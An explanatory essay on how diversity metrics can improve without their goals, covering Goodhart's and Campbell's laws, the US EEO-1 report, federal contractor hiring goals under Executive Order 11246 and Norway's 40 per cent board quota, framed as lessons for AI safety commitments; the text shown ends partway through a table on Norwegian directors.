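# Corporate diversity metrics and their lessons for AI safety commitments

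## What diversity metrics measure and how a number can improve without its goal

Diversity metrics are counts and percentages that organisations use to track how women, racial minorities and other under-represented groups fare in their workforces. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed job discrimination by race, colour, sex, religion and national origin, and from 1966 large employers had to send the federal government a yearly headcount of their staff by sex and race. Governments and companies have since added hiring goals, quotas for company boards, rules about whom to interview, training courses, mentoring schemes and published pledges. Most of these involve picking a number and reporting on it each year. AI companies now make comparable promises about the safety of their models.

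A diversity metric is a proxy, something countable that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure directly. For example, a board that wants fair promotions counts women managers because it can't measure fairness itself. Proxies are unavoidable, and they can be quite accurate when nobody cares about them, but they become less reliable when pay, contracts or reputations start to depend on them. Two social scientists independently described this pattern in the 1970s.

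### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, and his colleagues found a stable relationship in British data between the amount of money in the economy, incomes and interest rates. The Bank took this as one argument for lifting the direct limits on bank lending, which had been in force more or less continuously since 1939, reasoning that if the demand for money was predictable, interest rates alone could keep it in check. The limits were lifted in 1971, and within a couple of years the relationship had broken down. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that banks, now free to compete, bid so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Broad money, the measure the Bank had chosen to watch, shot up, while a narrower measure went on behaving normally. Goodhart saw much the same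 abroad, where the relationship that failed worst almost always involved the central bank's preferred measure.

Goodhart turned this into a joking footnote for a 1975 conference in Australia. He wrote that a pattern observed in statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). People have since applied the remark well beyond monetary policy, and Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people are rewarded for moving it.

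The American psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about how to evaluate social programmes, gave a more pessimistic version. He argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the harder people will try to corrupt it, and the more the indicator will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was the police clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that a department solves. Officers under pressure could put off recording a complaint until they had solved it, which makes the figure misleading. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed, which makes justice itself worse. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

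Goodhart's law and Campbell's law describe different damage. Goodhart's law covers the case where a firm's headcount may stop reflecting who really manages the firm. Campbell's law applies when counting makes the hiring process itself worse, for example if managers start to interview candidates who have no chance of the job just to have interviewed them.

### Four kinds of metric

Suppose the goal is that a company hires, pays and promotes people fairly. Some counts sit much nearer to that goal than others.

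Activity metrics, such as the number of courses held, people who attended and mentors who signed up, are the furthest from the goal. The company controls these figures completely and can raise any of them by spending money.

Process metrics record a step in a decision, most often whom managers interviewed. The best-known rule of this kind is the diverse slate, which requires that the people interviewed for a job include members of under-represented groups. The rule is linked to the goal because people must be interviewed to be hired, but the interviewers still choose whom they like.

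Representation is a group's share of the people in a given set of jobs. It reflects many decisions and everything else that affects who holds those jobs, such as who trained for the work, who lives nearby and who quit.

Outcome metrics, such as pay for the same work, promotion rates among comparable staff and findings of discrimination, describe how the company treated people. They come close to measuring the goal itself, but they are hard to get. To measure unequal pay, for example, someone must first decide which jobs and employees are comparable, and the parties can argue about that for years. An activity metric, such as the number of training courses held, is exact and available the same week. A company that wants to be certain of keeping its promise will therefore promise courses, even when its stated aim is fair pay.

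An organisation can set a target for any of these metrics, which is a number it says it will aim for. A government can also impose a quota, which is a number the organisation must reach or face a penalty. Either one creates the pressure that Goodhart and Campbell described.

### The EEO-1 report

Most American figures on workforce representation come from the EEO-1 report, a yearly form on which employers count staff by sex, race and broad job category. Employers file it with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the laws against workplace discrimination. Private companies with at least 100 employees must file it, as must federal contractors with at least 50.

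The form has changed less in sixty years than one might expect. The EEOC (2026) recounts its history in a proposed rule to abolish it. The 1966 version had nine job categories and four "minority" groups, and employers were to judge a worker's race by looking. In late 2005 the agency made self-identification the preferred method and split the category "officials and managers", bringing the total to ten. Before the split, a chief executive and the manager of one department could be counted in the same row. First-level and middle managers still share a row, so the form does not distinguish a regional head from someone recently given the title of manager. The agency added pay data in 2016 and dropped them in 2020 because it judged that the burden outweighed the practical use. The form now covers only representation, not applicants, promotions or pay.

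Individual reports are confidential, and the public normally sees only totals for industries and places. In April 2023, however, a journalist's lawsuit led the government to release the forms of some 19,000 federal contractors for 2016 to 2020. *Behind the Curtain of Workforce Diversity* (Bourveau, Flam and Le, 2026) used them to compare job levels within firms. Racial minorities made up 32% of the average firm's employees and 21% of its managers, while women made up 44% and 41%. Among the large listed companies in the data, women were about as common among managers as in the jobs from which firms usually promote people to manager, but their share fell at the executive level. The share of racial minorities fell at the step into management, and a single company-wide percentage would not show where either drop occurred.

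On 21 July 2026 the EEOC voted two to one to propose ending the form. The public would then know less about who holds the top positions at American companies, according to Greene's *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (2026). Most commenters at a hearing on 11 August opposed the change, according to *EEOC Proposes Rolling Back Certain Workforce Data Requirements, but Employer Obligations Remain* (2026), a note to employers from the law firm Jackson Lewis. Another law firm, Littler (2026), said that the timing of any final rule was uncertain and that the portal for the current year's filings had not opened in May as expected.

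### What representation shows

The vote reflects an older disagreement about the goal. One side wants equal treatment, meaning that an employer should judge each person without regard to race or sex. On this view representation is a poor sign of fairness, because applicant pools differ. If 15% of the qualified applicants for an engineering job are women, an employer that chooses fairly will hire roughly 15% women, and the gap from 50% is not evidence of how it treated applicants. The EEOC now argues along these lines. It cites court rulings that a statistical imbalance alone generally does not prove discrimination, and it reads Title VII as promising equal opportunity but not equal results. It adds that employers who must report such figures may discriminate to improve them. It also argues that an employer with balanced numbers may wrongly conclude that it has no discrimination to address,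 a point its opponents could accept.

The other side takes persistent gaps as evidence of unequal treatment. Unequal treatment can also shape the applicant pool, since people stop applying where they expect a refusal, and for a management job much of the pool already works for the firm. In national figures that Bourveau and colleagues plot, the Black share of middle managers was about half the Black share of all employees in both 2007 and 2021. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that former Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups see the EEO-1 as a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination, and that the agency has used it to set priorities and to inform some investigations. A rejected applicant usually knows about only one rejection, so finding a pattern requires access to the counts.

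Bourveau and colleagues compared firms in the same county, industry and year, which roughly means firms that recruit from the same pool of people. County, industry and year together accounted for 62% of the variation in the share of minority managers and 64% of the variation in the share of women managers. So most of the difference between firms follows where they are and what they do, as the pool argument predicts. The remainder, more than a third, is variation between firms that ought to face similar applicants. But the explained part could include unfairness, if a whole industry treats women badly in the same way, and the unexplained part could include fair differences, because firms in one industry and county can need quite different skills. The main disagreement is over how much of the pool itself to blame on past treatment, which a headcount cannot show.

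Critics on the left also object to the headcount. Plitmann's *Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard?* draws on legal scholars who call representation a "thin" version of the aim, because a firm can employ more Black workers and still segregate them within the workplace or leave them without influence.

United States law generally forbids employers from choosing people by race or sex to meet a numerical target. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that this protection is the same for members of majority and minority groups.

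### Three ways to reach 30%

An improved number may or may not mean progress towards the goal, whatever one thinks of that goal. For example, an invented firm has 100 managers, 20 of them women, and a target of 30%.

| What happens | Women managers | All managers | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 100 | 20.0% |
| Women win 10 posts that men used to hold | 30 | 100 | 30.0% |
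| The firm retitles 15 female supervisors as managers | 35 | 115 | 30.4% |
| The firm spins off a division with 34 male managers | 20 | 66 | 30.3% |

Retitling *r* women as managers adds *r* to both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the firm needs (20 + *r*) / (100 + *r*) to be at least 0.3, which first happens at *r* = 15. Removing *m* men shrinks only the bottom, and 20 / (100 − *m*) passes 0.3 at *m* = 34. All three firms have met the target, but only the one where women won ten posts has changed who manages. The retitled supervisors do the same work as before, and the 34 men still run their division under another company's name.

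A firm's diversity percentage can improve without progress toward the goal even if no one is dishonest. For example, selling a division for ordinary business reasons may improve it. Retitling supervisors as managers could even be real progress if they also got a manager's pay and authority.

The example gives three explanations for a better number. Two more apply to process and disclosure metrics, which the example leaves out. Evidence for each explanation appears in different records.

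1. Real change. Different people hold the jobs, or the employer treats people differently. The count rises while the definition of the job and the boundary of the firm stay put.
2. Relabelling. The organisation changes what a job, a person or an event is called. Duties and pay before and after the change give it away.
3. Leaving the rule's scope. The awkward cases move to where the rule does not apply, through a spin-off, a change of legal form or a contractor. One has to follow the cases that left.
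4. Performing the counted act after the decision is made. A manager promises a job to one person and then interviews another for the record, which is how some employers have met real interview rules on paper. The dates of the interview and of the decision settle the matter, if anyone kept them.
5. Changing what is disclosed. The firm publishes a more flattering figure, or publishes only in good years. Only somebody with access to the unpublished figures can tell.

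Selective disclosure is usually hard to study because the withheld figures are unknown, but the 2023 release of EEO-1 forms let Bourveau and colleagues check which of 830 listed contractors had already chosen to publish theirs. On average, 6.4% had. Where the share of minority managers was ten percentage points higher, the chance of publishing was about two percentage points higher, a third of the average rate. They found no such link for women managers. The finding is a correlation, and figures are missing for the roughly one third of listed contractors that objected to the release. Still, the voluntarily published reports made the share of minority managers at these contractors look higher than it was across all the released forms.

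### Edelman's symbolic structures

The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained why a programme that changes only its own number often goes undetected. She began with the vagueness of civil rights law. Title VII bans discrimination without spelling out how an employer can show that it does not discriminate. Employers and their personnel departments filled the gap with visible measures, which Edelman called symbolic structures, such as a written policy, an equal opportunity office, a complaints procedure and a training course. As these spread, they came to be seen as normal for a law-abiding company. Lawyers, and in time judges, began to accept their existence as a sign of compliance, often without much inquiry into whether they worked. The regulated firms had thus shaped the standard by which courts judged them, a process that Edelman, as Plitmann relates, called the "managerialization" of law.

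Corporate talk of diversity was one of Edelman's main examples. She and two colleagues studied articles in management journals and found that writers treated differences of lifestyle, thought and dress as the same kind of thing as race and sex. In Edelman's view, this had displaced an older legal aim of righting historical wrongs. The general result is surface compliance, which means meeting the recorded terms of a commitment without changing what it was meant to change. Surface compliance can last for decades if the people who check the commitment use the same proxy as the people who made it.

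Plitmann objects that Edelman doesn't criticize the law enough. In *Bakke* (1978), a case about university admissions, the Supreme Court let universities consider race to create a diverse student body, but not to make up for past exclusion. On this view, a company with a loose, cheerful idea of diversity is following the legal idea quite closely. The objection is stronger against Edelman's treatment of diversity than against her wider theory, because Title VII's ban on discrimination had a definite meaning long before *Bakke*, and the Court never directly addressed the diversity argument in its employment cases.

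Edelman described diversity programmes as window dressing that shields employers from lawsuits. Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev, sociologists who have measured the effects of such programmes, raised a more damaging objection in 2017. They argued that employers could not have picked useless programmes on purpose, because they did not know which ones were useless. That is plausible, but much of Edelman's mechanism would still hold, because a company that sincerely copies other companies will adopt the same structures and a court will accept them just as readily. The two accounts predict different responses to good evidence. Employers who were merely ignorant should drop a programme once they learn that it fails, while employers who keep it for legal protection have no reason to, because it protects them as well as before.

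## Hiring goals for United States federal contractors

Title VII left most employers to work out for themselves how to comply. Federal contractors had less freedom. For more than fifty years, the larger ones had to set written numerical hiring goals, which inspectors could ask to see. Researchers later obtained some of the inspectors' files and compared what each workplace had promised with its workforce a year later.

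### Executive Order 11246

The policy goes back to 1941, when A. Philip Randolph, who led a union of railway porters, threatened a mass march of black Americans on Washington. Less than a week before the planned date, Franklin Roosevelt barred federal contractors from discriminating. For the next twenty years, presidential committees promoted the rule, but almost nobody enforced it. In a 1961 order, John F. Kennedy became the first president to ask contractors for "affirmative action" and to threaten them with the loss of contracts. Lyndon Johnson's order of September 1965 made the Secretary of Labor responsible for enforcement.

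*Executive Order 11246* (National Archives, 1965) obliges contractors not to discriminate by race, colour, religion or national origin, and President Johnson added sex in 1967. Contractors must also take affirmative action to ensure that they treat applicants and staff without regard to these characteristics. This second duty sounds like a repetition of the ban, and for some years nobody could say exactly what it required. *The Effectiveness of Equal Employment Law and Affirmative Action Regulation* (Jonathan Leonard, 1985) quotes Edward Sylvester, who ran the enforcement office in 1967, as saying that affirmative action was "anything you have to do to get results".

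In 1968 the Comptroller General, who audits federal spending, ruled that this requirement was too vague, because bidders for a government contract are entitled to know the minimum they must do. The Labor Department responded by setting numerical goals, first in 1969 for building contractors in Philadelphia and Cleveland, then in 1970 for other industries. So the department adopted the goals partly because procurement law required something an official could check.

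The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) describes how the goals worked in their final form. A contractor with at least 50 employees and a contract of at least $50,000 had to write a yearly plan for each workplace, such as a plant or office. For each group of jobs, it compared the share of women and minorities with their "availability", its estimate of their share among the people it could reasonably recruit or promote. If 12% of the available electricians were from minorities but only 5% of a plant's electricians were, the plant had to set a goal of at least 12% and list the steps it would take. The regulations forbade treating this goal as a quota. They also gave contractors considerable discretion because they never precisely defined the local and qualified workforce, as the economist Conrad Miller points out in *The Persistent Effect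 of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017).

The government enforced the rules through compliance reviews. It picked an establishment, which then had to send in its plan and its records of hires, promotions and departures. Officers checked these at their desks and sometimes visited the site. If they found a serious fault, they sought a conciliation agreement, a written settlement that could include back pay. If that failed, they could send a show-cause notice, warning that the firm might lose the right to hold federal contracts. The last step was debarment, the loss of that right.

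The government rarely debarred contractors. It had debarred 26 firms in total by 1984, and none outside construction before 1974, according to Leonard's *What Promises Are Worth* (1984). Show-cause notices followed only 1 to 4% of reviews, and between a third and a half of them concerned basic paperwork, such as having no plan at all. Back pay under the 1973 and 1974 settlements averaged $63 a person. By 2001 the number of debarred firms had risen to only 43. The government later reinstated about 60% of them, half of those within ten months, according to Miller.

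Inspectors did not concentrate on the workplaces with the worst figures. *The Impact of Affirmative Action Regulation and Equal Employment Law* (Leonard, 1990) found that, among 7,968 establishments of defence contractors, inspectors reviewed 11% of those that employed no black men and 30% of those where black men made up 10 to 20% of the staff. Size probably explains much of this gap, because small workplaces are more likely to have no black men and less likely to be reviewed. The enforcement office had formal systems for finding establishments with few women or minority workers, but officials told Leonard that they never really used them and simply went to the largest firms and the growing ones. A contractor that inflated its goals to get rid of an inspector therefore had little to fear.

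### What the promises were worth

Some critics said the goals were really quotas. Laurence Silberman, who had helped introduce them as a senior Labor Department official, later concluded that employers anxious to avoid an inquiry had often set aside jobs for minorities regardless of qualifications. Other critics thought the goals were worthless. *What Promises Are Worth* was the first study to test either claim on the goals themselves.

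Leonard used the files of compliance reviews from the 1970s, most of them by the Defense Department, which had a reputation for strictness. Each file gave an establishment's current staff by race, sex and occupation, and its projection for the following year. Where inspectors came back a year later, the new file showed what had actually happened. Leonard found 4,479 establishments with reviews in consecutive years. The average numbers of employees looked like this, with the years of the commonest case:

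| Group | 1975 | Promised for 1976 | Actual 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 55 | 61 | 54 |
| Other minority men | 40 | 42 | 40 |
| White men | 623 | 615 | 602 |
| Black women | 35 | 39 | 35 |
| Other minority women | 21 | 23 | 22 |
| White women | 216 | 222 | 210 |
| All staff | 990 | 1,001 | 963 |

The average establishment promised to add 14 minority workers and added none. Its workforce shrank by 27. White men, who were 63% of the staff, lost 21 of those jobs, and white women lost six. The minority share therefore rose from 15.3% to 15.7%, short of the promised 16.5%. Leonard finds this striking because women and minorities usually have less seniority and lose more than their share of jobs when a workplace shrinks.

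Averages can't show whether an individual promise meant anything, since every establishment might have written down the same hopeful number. So Leonard ran a regression, which estimates how closely one quantity follows another across many cases:

actual growth in a group's share = α + β × promised growth in that share

Growth here is relative, so a share that goes from 5% to 5.5% has grown by 10%. If firms report their honest best forecasts, their errors should cancel out across thousands of establishments. Establishments that promise 10 points more growth than others will then deliver 10 points more on average, so β will be 1 and α will be 0. If firms instead write whatever will satisfy the inspector, their promises won't help predict growth, and β will be 0.

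| Group | β | Standard error | Extra growth for each 10 extra points promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 0.100 | 0.018 | 1.0 |
| Other minority men | 0.051 | 0.027 | 0.5 |
| White men | 0.194 | 0.036 | 1.9 |
| Black women | 1.65 | 0.020 | 16.5 |
| White women | 0.194 | 0.022 | 1.9 |

For four of the five groups, β is much closer to 0 than to 1. It is clearly above 0 for three of those four, but the result for other minority men could be due to chance. Establishments delivered far less than they promised, though those that promised more did deliver more. When Leonard added each establishment's past growth, its city, the year and the enforcement steps against it to the regression, the coefficients barely changed. The goal was usually the best single predictor of an establishment's later results, better than its own past record.

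Taken literally, the figure for black women means that each promised percentage point of growth brought more than a point and a half of actual growth, yet the average establishment employed 35 black women when it had promised 39. Leonard does not explain the figure. A few very small groups could have produced it, because an establishment with one black woman that hires two more records growth of 200%. The other four coefficients are more reliable evidence.

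A low β also doesn't distinguish exaggeration from bad forecasting. These establishments expected to grow by 1% and shrank by 3%, so they overpromised for white men too. Leonard thinks this was partly strategic, because a firm that promises to hire more people of every kind does not have to say whose place the new minority workers will take. But some of it must have been ordinary optimism, because establishments that grew by at least 10% kept much closer to their goals. Leonard suggests that inspectors should have first checked whether the forecast for total staff was reasonable.

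The enforcement tools did much worse than the goals, and Leonard called the policy "effective in its whole and ineffective in its parts". Inspectors required interim progress reports from a third of the establishments, with no significant effect on their workforces a year later. The 122 establishments that signed conciliation agreements then had faster growth in the share of white men and no significant change for anyone else. The 24 establishments that received show-cause notices did not change significantly. Reviews before the award of a large contract, when the government should have had the most leverage, made a significant difference only for black women.

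That comparison can mislead because inspectors presumably used the harshest tools on the most stubborn firms. A tool that works on those firms can look useless when they are compared with firms that needed no pushing. Leonard tried to account for this by controlling for each establishment's past growth and initial faults, but conceded that these controls might be inadequate.

It is also hard to tell whether the goals had any effect. A manager who already planned to hire more black workers would naturally have promised more, and the pressure Leonard could observe explained only 1 to 6% of the variation in goals. Leonard argues that government pressure must have had some effect, because reviewed contractors did better than unreviewed ones in the same industry and region. This is a good argument for reviews but a weaker one for goals, because a firm under review might have changed its hiring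 for fear of a Title VII lawsuit, whatever goal it had set. The goals do not appear to have worked as quotas at the average establishment, since firms routinely missed them and faced almost no consequences. A few firms may still have earmarked jobs, as Silberman believed.

### Contractors against everyone else

A much larger comparison provided evidence that reviews worked. In *Employment and Occupational Advance Under Affirmative Action* (1984), Leonard matched the EEO-1 reports of 68,690 establishments for 1974 and 1980, covering more than 16 million employees. In 1974, about 41,000 of the establishments belonged to federal contractors. The regressions controlled for size, growth, industry, region and type of workforce.

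| Group | Extra change in share at contractors, 1974–80 | Further change at reviewed contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | +0.11 points | +0.32 points |
| Other minority men | +0.02 (not significant) | +0.23 |
| Black women | +0.14 | +0.15 |
| White women | +0.25 | −0.35 |
| White men | −0.61 | −0.32 |

Black men held 7.3% of contractors' jobs in 1974, so an extra 0.11 points over six years is modest. Leonard calculated in 1985 that the number of jobs held by black men grew 3.8% more at contractors than elsewhere over the period, and another 7.9% more at contractors that were reviewed. The effect of the whole programme on black men's employment comes to 0.84% a year.

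Leonard suggests that the result for white women may come from the baseline that inspectors chose. Women were entering the workforce everywhere in the 1970s, so if an inspector asked a firm only to employ more women than it had the year before, and not more than its competitors did, the firm could comply without doing anything unusual. This would also explain how a programme could appear active but have weak results.

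Some errors in the data hide part of the effect. For example, 27% of the establishments that Leonard counted as non-contractors in 1974 appeared as contractors by 1980. Movement between firms makes the effect look larger. If a contractor hires a skilled black worker away from a non-contractor, the gap between the two widens, although the number of black workers in skilled jobs has not changed. Leonard acknowledges this for skilled jobs. The comparison therefore shows that contractors changed who worked for them, but it is weaker evidence about the country as a whole.

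### An average that falls while every share rises

Affirmative action was supposed to help people move up as well as in. Four earlier studies, covering 1966 to 1973, had found that contractors employed more black men but mainly in less skilled jobs. To test this for the later 1970s, Leonard built an index of occupational status, which is the average pay of the jobs that a group holds:

index = Σ (fraction of the group's members in job *i*) × (pay in job *i*)

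The index holds pay fixed at 1969 levels, so only movement between jobs can change it. Leonard used it but warned at length against relying on it alone. A hypothetical firm with 100 labourers and 100 managers shows why.

| | Labourers from the group (pay 20) | Managers from the group (pay 60) | Members of the group | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 5 | 15 | 500 / 15 = 33.3 |
| After | 20 | 6 | 26 | 760 / 26 = 29.2 |

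The group's share has risen from 10% to 20% among labourers and from 5% to 6% among managers. Yet its average pay has dropped by an eighth, without anyone taking a pay cut. The group gained ten labourers and one manager, so labourers went from two thirds of its members to more than three quarters. This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in who is being averaged.

The index can also overstate a firm's progress. If the same firm had started with 10 labourers and 5 managers from the group and dismissed six of the labourers, the group's average would have risen to 42.2 without any promotions. The index also misses promotions within a broad category, such as from junior to senior clerk, because it counts both jobs as clerks.

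Leonard therefore looked at each occupation separately. Black men's share rose faster at contractors than elsewhere in every occupation except labourers and white-collar trainees. Among managers, the extra gain was about 8% of black men's 1974 share. The index also rose 2% more for black men at contractors than at other establishments, and a further 1% at reviewed contractors. For white women, the results within occupations were mixed and often negative.

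### Did firms just change the job titles?

All of this depends on forms that the firms filled in themselves. A contractor could have raised its figures by moving jobs that many black workers or women already held into a higher category, as the invented firm with 15 retitled supervisors did. Leonard credits the economists James Smith and Finis Welch with showing in 1984 that such reporting may have exaggerated part of the occupational progress. It is not clear from Leonard's account how large that part is.

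Relabelling does not seem to explain all of black men's occupational gains at contractors. When an employer reclassifies black labourers as craft workers, the black share among labourers has to fall, and Leonard generally found no such losses in the lower occupations. Black men's share of labouring jobs did fall slightly at contractors, but the change was not significant. The evidence is less reassuring for Hispanic, Asian and American Indian men, whose share fell in labouring and machine-operating jobs and rose in white-collar ones. That shift could reflect either real promotion or relabelling.

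Pay is the other reason to think contractors did more than change job titles on government forms. Using a 1978 household survey of men in the 43 largest metropolitan areas, Leonard found that wages were higher in industries where contractors employed a larger share of the workers. A standard increase in that share went with 8% higher wages for non-white men and 6% for white men. This is hard to explain by relabelling, since the figures came from workers, not employers. But the survey covers only one year, and industries with many contractors may have paid non-white men relatively well for reasons unrelated to the order.

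### Twice as many reviews

After Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, the enforcement office doubled the number of compliance reviews while its staff and real budget shrank. Leonard explains that it did this by doing more desk checks and fewer in-depth audits. It also filed fewer complaints and phased out back pay. To anyone who judged the programme by its number of reviews, it would have seemed to be getting stronger.

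Black employment grew more slowly at contractors than at other firms between 1980 and 1984. Before 1980, an establishment that grew by 10% could be expected to increase its black male staff by 17% if it was a contractor and 12% if it was not. After 1980, the figures were 10% and 11%. Consistent with this, Kalev and Dobbin (2006) found in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* that compliance reviews seem better able than lawsuits to bring about lasting change in companies, but that this depends on the regulatory climate. In the 1970s, the number of reviews was a fair proxy for pressure on contractors because a review usually involved a serious look at a workplace.

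### After the contract ends

Leonard thought that contractors in the 1980s were returning to the hiring patterns they had before the government pressured them to change. Miller reached nearly the opposite conclusion by following the same workplaces over time in EEO-1 data from 1978 to 2004. Companies win and lose federal contracts for reasons mostly unrelated to whom they employ. Miller could therefore take 36,030 establishments that became contractors and later stopped, line them up by the year of each change, and compare them with establishments that never had a contract.

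Before the contract, the black share of employees at these establishments was flat relative to the others. It started to rise as soon as they became contractors and was about 0.8 percentage points higher after five years. The share kept rising after the contract ended, by another 0.8 points over five years. Black employees made up about 14% of the workforce at the average establishment in the sample.

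Companies kept hiring black workers after they stopped being federal contractors, which suggests they had not been doing so only to please the government. They don't seem to have been preparing for the next contract either, because former contractors were no more likely to win one than firms that had never had one, and those that did win another had not behaved differently in the meantime from those that didn't. Miller argues instead that the rules had pushed employers to adopt better ways of judging applicants, such as trained personnel staff, job tests and links with schools, which were worth keeping once a firm had paid for them. The evidence for this is only suggestive, and Miller can't rule out other explanations, such as managers changing their minds about black applicants.

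The persistence of these gains also casts doubt on older comparisons of contractors with non-contractors, including Leonard's for the 1980s. If former contractors keep the gains, counting them as ordinary non-contractors makes the programme look weaker than it was. Miller found a larger effect than earlier studies had, particularly for the years after the Reagan cuts.

The economist Fidan Kurtulus (2015), in *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women*, followed more than 100,000 firms from 1973 to 2003. Black and Native American men and women gained the most, much of the gain came within four years of winning a contract, and it lasted after the contract ended. White women's share fell on average. Kurtulus and Miller both find lasting gains but disagree about their size. Adding up the published estimates for black men and women, Miller puts Kurtulus's immediate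 gain at less than 0.1 points and interprets the same tables as showing that it had vanished as early as four years after a firm became a contractor. Kurtulus studied whole firms and Miller studied single workplaces, which may explain some of the difference.

More recent evidence is less favourable to the programme. Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor (2022), in *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, linked census records of individual workers in 19 states to federal contracts and audits for 2001 to 2014. Using a design modelled on Miller's, they found that winning a contract had no significant effect on the minority share of staff or of new hires. The most optimistic reading of their estimates is a 0.65% increase in the minority share.

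*Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* also tests the effect of requiring contractors to write an affirmative action plan with goals. It compares firms with contracts above $50,000, which had to write a plan, with firms below that line, which did not. The requirement made no significant difference, even at firms that employed well below the expected number of minority workers, so the result can't be explained by firms having already met their goals. Audits had no detectable effect either. They reached only about 1% of contractors a year and were close to random from a firm's point of view, which makes them a fair test. A 2025 revision of the paper describes a disconnect between complying with the law as written and making changes that affect the workforce, which amounts to surface compliance.

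Amano-Patiño and colleagues partly blame the enforcement office's budget, since its staff shrank by 28% between 2001 and 2010. That would explain why there were few audits, but not why the audited firms didn't change. It seems likelier that audits themselves had changed, because a firm in the 2000s could pass by having a complete plan on file. Leonard had already found that correcting faults in the plan had little effect on who got hired in the 1970s, but reviews themselves still had an effect then.

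### Revocation

On 21 January 2025 Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 and told the enforcement office to stop holding contractors responsible for taking affirmative action. DCI Consulting's *Regulatory Updates* records that the acting Secretary of Labor halted all enforcement, including pending cases, three days later. The regulations remained until 26 October 2026, when the Department of Labor's final rule removed them. The department argued that much of the framework was legally vulnerable because it conflicted with the Constitution and civil rights law.

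The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Putting an End to the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs* (2025) backs the change and argues that the office never had authority to adopt the regulations it enforced. The National Partnership for Women & Families, an advocacy group, replies that the order never required preferences or quotas. House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats (2025) pointed out that Trump's first administration had boasted of the office's record recoveries, $40.6 million in the 2019 fiscal year. Leonard's finding that firms mostly missed their goals supports the claim that the goals did not work as quotas. It can't settle the legal question, because a goal may have led a firm to prefer some applicants by race even if the firm missed it.

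Contractors' diversity programmes are now themselves under scrutiny. In March 2026 Trump signed an order against discrimination in these programmes. *Executive Order 11246 Redux* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that the order spreads enforcement across several agencies and does not cover sex discrimination.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how the revocation has affected hiring, and earlier studies point to different outcomes. If Miller is right, former contractors will keep hiring much as before. If the findings for 2001 to 2014 still hold, the order was having little effect on hiring by the time it was revoked. Leonard's figures for the 1980s suggest that black employment at contractors will start to lag. The effect of the revocation will be hard to isolate because companies were dropping voluntary targets at about the same time. A test like Leonard's or Miller's would also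 need the EEO-1 reports, which the EEOC has proposed to abolish.

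## Norway's 40 per cent rule for company boards

American contractors routinely missed their hiring goals and almost never lost a contract for it. Norway set a much heavier penalty for missing its quota. In December 2003 its parliament passed a law requiring women and men each to hold at least 40% of the seats on the boards of public limited companies, and from 2006 a company that did not comply faced forced dissolution. By April 2008 every company still covered by the law had complied. Researchers have since used Norway's unusually detailed public registers to study what else changed.

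### How the rule became binding

Norway's quota covered only public limited companies, or ASAs, which resemble British plcs. Only an ASA can list its shares on the Oslo stock exchange, although many don't. The other main form of limited company, the private limited company or AS, has lighter rules. In 2003 Norway had 581 ASAs and about 100,000 ASs, most of them tiny.

*Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited* (Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn, 2022) traces how the law came about. In February 2002 Ansgar Gabrielsen, the minister of trade and industry, told a tabloid that he supported a quota, against the policy of his own Conservative party, and retracted the statement the next day. Two weeks later the government proposed a quota anyway. Under the 2003 law, the quota would lapse if companies reached 40 per cent voluntarily by 2005. But women's average share of board seats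 at ASA companies (public limited companies) was only 17 per cent in 2005, up from 8 per cent in 2003, according to *Breaking the Glass Ceiling* (Bertrand, Black and colleagues, 2014, revised 2017). In December 2005 a new government made the rule binding and gave existing companies two years to comply.

The exact 40% figure applies only to boards of ten or more. Smaller boards must have a minimum number of each sex, such as two on a board of five, which was the typical size. Where employees elect some of the directors, the law counts the shareholders' directors separately. *Does mandatory gender balance work* (Bøhren and Staubo, 2013) reports that 72 companies got an extension to the end of February 2008 and that the government had not dissolved any company. A company could avoid the rule by becoming an AS (a private limited company).

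Women's average share of ASA board seats reached 40% in 2008 and stayed there. On AS boards, which the rule didn't cover, their share went from 15% in 2002 to 17% in 2013 (Institute for Social Research, 2014). Average board size stayed at five, so companies didn't just add seats for women. Between 2001 and 2008, the number of women on ASA boards rose from 104 to 581, while the number of men fell from 1,938 to 919, partly because there were fewer ASAs. Companies could hardly have met the rule by relabelling other positions as directorships, since the law defines who is a director.

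Whether this made the law a success depends on its purpose. Bertrand and colleagues describe its main aim as getting more women into top corporate jobs generally and narrowing the pay gap there. The government's bill also suggested that more varied boards would make better decisions and more money, though Eckbo and colleagues regard the motive as gender politics, unrelated to company performance. Reaching 40% is enough if the goal was for women to share control of large companies, but if the goal was better careers for women in business, the evidence has to include women who never joined a board.

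### The new directors

Business leaders had objected that Norway did not have enough qualified women. Bertrand and colleagues tested this by linking board appointments from 1998 to 2014 to registers that record the education, earnings and employer of every Norwegian aged 16 to 64. The table describes directors in the year before they joined the board.

| | Women, 1998–2003 | Women, 2009–14 | Men, 1998–2003 | Men, 2009–14 |
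|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of education | 14.4 | 15.3 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Business degree | 24% | 40% | 35% | 40% |
| MBA | 11% | 23% | 21% | 25% |
| Top tenth of earners for their age and degree | 44% | 52% | 61% | 63% |
| Among the five best-paid at their employer | 31% | 37% | 53% | 58% |

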